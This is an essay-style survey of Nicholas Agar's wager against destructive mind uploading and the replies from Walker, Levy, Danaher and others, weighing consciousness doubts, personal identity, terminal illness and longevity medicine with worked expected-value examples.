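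Some enthusiasts would not apply any discount. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, an essay on the Carboncopies foundation's website, cites Walker's 2014 chapter to support the view that personal identity is more like a type than a token. That view goes further than Walker's 2011 position. Anyone who holds it will set t at 1 and face the wager as Agar first described it, with a bar of 1.25. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the related point that transhumanists in general may have values so different from Agar's that they would assess the costs and benefits quite differently. They might put both t and C higher than Agar would, and he could not use the wager to show that they are wrong.

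### The terminal illness exception

Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill, for which he thanks Walker in a note. It would apply if scientists learned to upload people well before medicine reached longevity escape velocity. According to *Should we Upload Our Minds?*, Agar had already conceded in the book that similar reasoning is persuasive for terminally ill people who pay a company to freeze their bodies in the hope of a later cure.

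Agar thinks such cases will be rare because he expects escape velocity to come first. Even if it does not, he thinks people who are not terminally ill should put their hopes in longevity medicine, which he considers relatively safe. He also thinks recommendations about AI research today should give more weight to the more likely order of events.

*Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a later post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, questions whether the order of events matters to the patient's decision. If longevity treatments do not exist by the time a patient faces the choice, and uploading is the only way to go on living, it does not help to know that the treatments had once seemed likely to arrive first. This is a fair objection if Agar's forecast is meant to guide the patient. The forecast is still relevant to how many such patients there will be, and so to Agar's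 advice about research.

Danaher also considers a patient who can get a treatment that buys some time but not yet the whole set. Perhaps this person should take the treatment and hope that better ones follow, a prospect that raises S. Suppose the treatment gives the dying patient a 20 percent chance of reaching escape velocity and a full life worth 1, and otherwise leaves S at 0.05. Staying is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and the value an upload's life must exceed to justify uploading rises from 0.125 to 0.6. An upload's life could easily be worth more than that. Danaher likewise thinks that the possible benefits of uploading could outweigh a few more months of biological life.

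Longevity medicine might not help Walker's stroke patient much either. A therapy that regrew the lost tissue would presumably not bring back the memories, since the new cells would have nothing to copy them from. The patient might live for centuries in a diminished state. The extra years would raise S somewhat but not restore the academic career or the sharp memory, so such cases could persist after Agar's dying patients had become rare.

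Waiting until the alternative is bad enough is also risky. In Blackford and Broderick's collection, Broderick suggests that senility or a lingering disease may kill too many brain cells for a later scan to work, and that an early scan may be the most reliable. Walker's patient has to choose on the night before the stroke for much the same reason. Someone with early dementia would have to decide while S was still fairly high, because by the time it fell to 0.05 there might be little left to record.

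If doctors could also offer Broderick's stem-cell body, the dying patient would face Agar's original bet again. The patient would lose the old token with either the new body or the robot. If the new body is healthy and certain to be conscious, it is worth t, while the robot is worth p × t × C. The t cancels, so the robot is the better choice only if C is above 1/p, or 1.25 with Agar's figure for p. Searle's doubt would again be a reason to avoid the computer, however ill the patient is.

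The forum post on Agar's article predicts that few people will face the wager. Cryonics companies refuse to accept suicides, and the post's author expects uploading to develop similarly, with scanners that either leave the brain unharmed or operate only on people who have died. For someone who has died, S is 0, so any chance of a worthwhile life is an improvement.

### Copying without destroying the original

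A harmless scanner appears to let the customer have both outcomes, since the customer can walk home while the copy becomes superintelligent. Agar can easily imagine customers giving up the original anyway, because superintelligent machines might find their old selves embarrassing, as we might if an australopithecine version of ourselves were still around.

Agar's objection to sparing the original is political. Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist, had argued that liberal democracy depends on citizens being roughly equal in fact, and wondered what would become of political rights if some people were bred with saddles on their backs and others with boots and spurs. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, thought that a democracy could still guarantee equal treatment to enhanced and unenhanced people. Agar grants that Hughes's principles might work while the gap stays moderate and fairly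 constant. But if Kurzweil is right, the powers of uploads will grow exponentially while those of ordinary humans stay the same or rise slowly, and Agar sees little chance of a stable social compact between the two groups. He has the same worry about machines that only behave as if they were superintelligent, so the objection holds even if Searle is right and the copies have no minds.

This is a reason for a society to restrict copying, but it gives an individual customer much less reason to refuse. One more upload would hardly alter the balance of power, and anyone who refused would still have to live among other people's copies. Agar's case against destructive uploading relied only on the customer's own interests, but here he has to appeal to the effects of many people making the same choice.

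Walker's theory does give the customer a selfish reason to be disappointed. Walker holds that the traveller who stays on Earth has a better claim to be the original person than the replica on Mars does. By the same reasoning, the person who walks home from the kiosk has a better claim to be the customer than the copy does. But the copy gets the enhancements, and the person who walks home is no cleverer than before and will still age.

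The copy might still be valuable as insurance, since the type would survive if the original later had a stroke or died. Walker does not say whether a second token benefits the customer while the first is alive, and owning two copies of *Hamlet* does not give anyone more of the play. If the benefit comes only when the original dies, the copy may by then have spent decades thinking a million times faster than a human being, and may no longer be the same type of person.

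## Agar's counter-replies and later responses, 2012–2026

Agar seems never to have answered Walker's article in print. In *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (Agar 2012), he replied instead to Neil Levy, a philosopher then at Oxford who had criticised the wager. Agar and Walker continued to discuss machine minds. Agar thanks Walker for comments on *How to Treat Machines that Might Have Minds* (Agar 2019), which he also presented at Walker's university. One section of Agar's *Dialogues on Human Enhancement* (2024) takes its heading from Walker's book *Happy-People-Pills for All*, but that book is about mood, and none of the headings in *Dialogues* mentions uploading.

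### Survival by copying

Agar comes closest to answering Walker in a 2016 chapter on uploading and personal identity in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*. Campbell and Nyholm, who reviewed the collection, report that he tries to show that "survival by copying" is impossible. He starts from the claim that nobody can die, split in two, fuse with someone else or move to another body without a "significant interference". An interference is significant if it disrupts something that identity consists in according to a leading theory, such as psychological or bodily continuity, or the tie between body and soul. Copying need not disrupt any of these. A harmless scanner leaves the person's mind and body as they were, so the person cannot have moved into the copy. If the scanner then destroys the brain, it kills the person and leaves only a copy.

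Campbell and Nyholm object that Agar draws his list of interferences only from theories on which nobody could survive by copying. He gives little reason for leaving out others, notably Parfit's. Walker could make the same objection. He can agree that a harmless scan leaves the token where it was, just as printing a second copy of *Hamlet* does not interfere with the first, and add that the type now exists in two places.

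The chapter also makes a stronger claim than the wager needs. In 2011 Agar tried to avoid the metaphysics of uploading. But if nobody can survive by copying, the customer dies even if the robot is conscious, and Agar doesn't need Searle's argument.

Agar does not always base his arguments on the body. Danaher notes, in his IEET series on a later book of Agar's, that Agar relies on the psychological account when he argues that radical enhancement threatens identity. Walker defends this account for person-types, so this argument is harder for him to dismiss.

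### How much doubt is too much

Levy's main target is Agar's claim in *Humanity's End* that the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. As Danaher explains in an IEET post, Levy takes this to imply that people should avoid any action that might kill them. Nobody could live by that rule, since even crossing a road carries some risk of death.

The rule would also forbid some of the enhancements Agar offers as the safer alternative. Agar expects people to replace peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process visual information, and to stop before reaching the parts essential to conscious experience. This assumes that the brain divides neatly enough for surgeons to know where to stop. If it does not, an implant could also end consciousness. Levy thinks genetic modification carries a comparable risk.

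Agar replied that the payoffs are finite, so probabilities do matter, and the risk of death has to be large enough to take seriously. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher treats this as a significant concession, but Agar had already said much the same in his 2011 article, which appeared in the same month as Levy's criticism of the book. The break-even rule also answers Levy's example of crossing a road. Under that rule, an action with a one in a million chance of death is worth taking if it makes life better by more than about a millionth, and most reasons for crossing a road meet that threshold.

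In 2019 Agar suggested that a credence of 0.001 might be appropriate for the claim that a tree suffers when someone cuts it down, and that the person with the axe can generally disregard a probability that small. To defend the wager, he therefore has to show that doubt about strong AI should be much larger than one in a thousand.

He relies on a principle of epistemic modesty. If other people disagree with you about a matter of fact, have equally good access to it, and have no ulterior motive, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Searle's supporters meet these conditions, but tobacco companies that praise the health benefits of cigarettes do not.

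Agar adds that philosophical views depend on one another. He is a physicalist, meaning he thinks everything is physical, but he admits that he could be wrong, and he thinks strong AI is less probable if he is. The effect may be small. For example, suppose someone gives physicalism a credence of 0.9, and gives strong AI a credence of 0.85 if physicalism is true and 0.35 if it is false. Their overall credence in strong AI should be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8, only five percentage points lower than if they were certain of physicalism. Danaher warns that anyone who combines enough uncertain claims can make virtually anything look improbable.

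Agar illustrates what taking opponents seriously involves by imagining an omniscient being who offers you a bet on your favourite philosophical doctrines. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is pretty sure of physicalism but would not bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates Searle's Wager in a more general form and gives no new reason to accept it.

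The prize is also too small. Someone 99.9 percent sure of physicalism should still refuse to risk death for a hundred dollars, so a refusal is almost no evidence of how much they doubt it. A more informative bet would offer to make the rest of the player's life twice as good. By the break-even rule, a player would have to be more than 50 percent confident to accept.

Agar's 2019 article has a better example, because the potential gain is large. You meet Sam on a dating site, get on very well for months, and then learn that Sam is an android with a computer for a brain. You are 70 percent confident that Sam has a mind. Agar compares this to a detective telling you that there is a 70 percent chance that your partner loves you and a 30 percent chance that your partner feels only contempt and indifference and is after your money. He suspects that many people would find that much uncertainty unacceptable.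 Here too the alternative matters, since someone who could easily meet another partner has less reason to take the risk than someone who expects to remain alone.

The same doubt can be a reason not to destroy machines. In another of Agar's examples, a researcher plans to dismantle Alex, a machine that converses like a human being and says it wants to go on existing. The researcher has a 0.3 credence that machines can think, and Agar compares dismantling Alex to poisoning three of ten plates of pasta and serving one at random. Someone who refused to upload because the robot might be mindless would still have a strong reason not to destroy an existing robot.

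### What experts believe

Levy argues in *Searle's Wager* that uploading is less likely to cause death than Agar recognises. According to Danaher, Levy also doubts that losing consciousness would amount to dying, and appeals to a modified version of the view that a person is a living organism. This rightly puzzled Agar, because uploading replaces the organism with a machine. Permanent unconsciousness would also be worth avoiding if it did not count as death.

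Agar expected most experts to side with Levy about the probability. In 2011 he guessed that a poll of philosophers of mind would reveal some hostility to Searle's argument, and he called the idea that computation can capture the workings of the brain a "dominant ideology" among them. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, suggests that he was too pessimistic about Searle's support in the profession as a whole. About two-thirds of those who answered the question about the Chinese Room accepted or leaned towards the view that the room does not understand Chinese, and fewer than a fifth took the opposite view. Asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, about 54 percent answered that the person would die and 27 percent that the person would survive.

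Given these results, modesty requires more doubt than Agar's 20 percent. Among the philosophers who took a side on uploading, only about one in three chose survival. A candidate who put the chance of survival at one in three would need life as an upload to be three times as good as a long biological life to justify uploading. However, the question does not separate consciousness from identity, so some who chose death may have thought that the emulation would be conscious but would be somebody else. Nor does the number of votes measure the quality of the arguments. Still, the poll is a poor basis for the confidence of 95 percent or more that would make uploading attractive for a small gain.

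In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes that nobody can yet say definitively whether AI could be conscious, because researchers do not agree on the minimum conditions sufficient for consciousness. He doubts that computation is enough. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) describes a prize-winning essay in which Seth argues that consciousness is inseparable from life. This requirement is stricter than Searle's, which a nonliving device could in principle meet.

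McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that biological theorists, who are sceptical of conscious machines, and functional theorists, who are sympathetic to them, both overestimate what the evidence tells us. He concludes that only agnosticism is justified. An agnostic need not assign a credence of exactly 0.5, but anyone near that figure has far more doubt than Agar's 80 percent believer.

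### Whether evidence could reduce the doubt

Agar's 2011 argument implies that neither implants nor testimony would settle whether a replacement is conscious, because an unconscious one could give all the same answers. Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* gives a similar warning about chips that replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness. If the chips cannot support consciousness, the patient becomes what philosophers call a zombie, a nonconscious imitation of the earlier person. The article adds that even if the chips work, too many changes may leave somebody else in the patient's place.

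Agar grants that a mind using all the computing power in the universe might solve the problem, but the candidate must decide before becoming anything like that. He doubts that moderately enhanced people will be clever enough. Modern scientists treat ancient Greek physics and biology as mere curiosities, he argues, while philosophers still take Greek ideas about consciousness seriously, despite having far better tools for studying the brain. This is weak evidence about enhanced people, because their intelligence would have improved as well as their tools.

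By 2019 Agar was more willing to treat behaviour as evidence. He argued that if engineers built a computer that behaved just as an intelligent human would, everyone should become more confident that there will be machines that think. Even Searle should, unless he was already completely certain that there never will be. The computer would remove one reason for doubt, which is that engineers may never manage to build anything so capable.

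A customer at the kiosk already knows that the robots behave like people, but still needs to know whether they are conscious. Agar compares the machine's behaviour to a bloody knife, which can make it more likely both that Ralph committed a murder and that he cut his hand slicing bread, while making it less likely that he had no knife at all. Similarly, the behaviour can make it more likely both that the machine thinks and that it is an unthinking imitation. It favours the first possibility over the second only if engineers were more likely to produce such behaviour in a world where computers can think.

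Agar imagines that a follower of Searle who was 70 percent confident that no computer can think drops to 65 percent after seeing the machine. For this change to be correct, the machine's success must be about 1.26 times as probable if computers can think as if they cannot. There might be such a difference if consciousness helps to produce intelligent behaviour, since an imitation would then be harder to build. The same evidence would raise another person's credence in strong AI from 0.8 to about 0.83. To justify uploading, the life of a successful upload would then have to be 1.20 times as good as a biological one, instead of 1.25 times, which is unlikely to change many decisions.

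Agar also explains why people have better evidence about brains than about computers. Each of us has some reason to believe, from our own case, that a biological brain is enough to produce conscious feelings. He thinks that if a scan revealed a computer in your partner's head, you should become less confident that their declarations of love came with any feelings. A successful upload would have the same kind of evidence about computers, but could not share it with anyone still deciding whether to upload.

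The public may become more confident that machines have minds than the evidence justifies. Pascal advised doubters to attend church in the hope that sincere belief would follow, and Agar suggests that a small rational increase in confidence could start a similar process with machines. People who lived among convincing robots might come to assume that the robots had minds. Future customers might then enter the uploading kiosk without hesitation, even though nobody had answered Searle's argument.

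### What an enhanced person would want

Levy also objects that Agar judges the gains from our position but the losses from that of the customer at the kiosk. In Levy's example, which Danaher retells for the IEET, you can have £1 million for certain or a 1 percent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but a multimillionaire might prefer the gamble because another million would make little difference to them. Similarly, biological enhancement would be a large gain for people who now expect to die within decades, but the customer will already have it.

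Agar answers that the larger prize may not appeal to the customer either. He thinks the universe-filling intelligence Kurzweil forecasts might resemble a hive mind, with little individuality and with values alien to ours. Danaher replies that uploading need not lead to such an explosion of intelligence. He adds that a more modest upload might then offer little beyond what an enhanced and indefinitely long biological life would.

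Another of Levy's examples concerns whether to invest in uploading research today. A man in his early fifties has no interest in bridge but learns it anyway, because he may enjoy it when he retires. People could likewise invest in uploading in case they later want it. Agar accepts the reasoning about bridge, because the man can expect a recognisably human retirement, but denies that it extends to a nonbiological existence that might not even be his own.

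The comparison with growing up is the hardest for Agar to answer. He addressed it in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar 2014). He writes that parents should stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army because the future adult will have better-informed desires. But most children want to grow up, whereas most adults do not expect to become posthuman. An adult who loves a spouse or the novels of Jane Austen can therefore reject an imagined superintelligence's judgment that these attachments are worthless. Agar sees nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, or about being a chimpanzee, but thinks his own values make it imprudent for him to become either.

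This reply implies that if a child firmly resolved not to grow up, they would have no prudential reason to grow up, which is hard to believe, because it makes children subject to their adult selves' judgment only if they want to become adults. Agar also says that adults who expect radical enhancement should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves would know. Kurzweil and his followers expect it. They may still worry that the upload will not be conscious, but Agar can no longer tell them that their present desires put a low limit on what successful uploading would be worth.

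Danaher asked whether people could avoid the problem by changing gradually, with each stage closely linked to the one before. Agar replied that dementia is still worth preventing when it comes on slowly. The comparison is fair if the person loses what they most value, but it does not show that enhancement would cause that loss.

### A much longer life

Uploading might also offer a much longer life, and Agar's doubts about superintelligence do not apply to that benefit. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of an enormously long life can dominate a person's expected well-being, and their argument does not depend on the upload becoming more intelligent. Agar states in his letter that his argument from identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. To discount the benefit of a much longer life, he would have to apply the lesson of his lottery to years as well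 as to intelligence, and argue that the second thousand years are worth less than the first.

An invented example shows how steep the decline would have to be. Suppose a biological life would last 1,000 years and a successful upload's life 1,000,000. If every year is worth the same, the upload's life is 1,000 times as good, and even a 1 percent chance of surviving makes uploading the better bet. Now suppose each tenfold increase in length adds the same fixed amount of value, counting from a life of one year. The million-year life is then only twice as good as the thousand-year one. At Agar's figure of 0.8, uploading is worth 1.6 and staying is worth 1, so the customer should still upload. But if, on Walker's theory, losing the token halves the value of the upload's life, uploading is worth only 0.8 and the customer should stay.

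Gustafsson and Kosonen's conclusion depends on what matters in survival and how to count the value of several future people who continue from one original. For example, a customer who cares only about the token gains nothing from a copy, even if it lasts a million years.

Delay may be a better answer for Agar than diminishing returns. A person with centuries of healthy biological life ahead can postpone the scan. Waiting 100 years would take up at most a ten-thousandth of a million-year life and would leave time for new evidence or a safer procedure, although accidents would remain a danger. If Agar is right that no evidence will settle the question, that person may wait in vain, but will have enjoyed the biological life in the meantime.

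Only someone who already has the longevity treatments can delay uploading. Danaher's objection to Agar's timeframes therefore also applies here, since a forecast made today cannot help a future patient if the treatments have not arrived. At the end of 2026, medicine has not reached longevity escape velocity and nobody can upload a human mind. Agar still expects the treatments first because they require less knowledge of the brain, and faster research could bring both technologies closer without changing their order.
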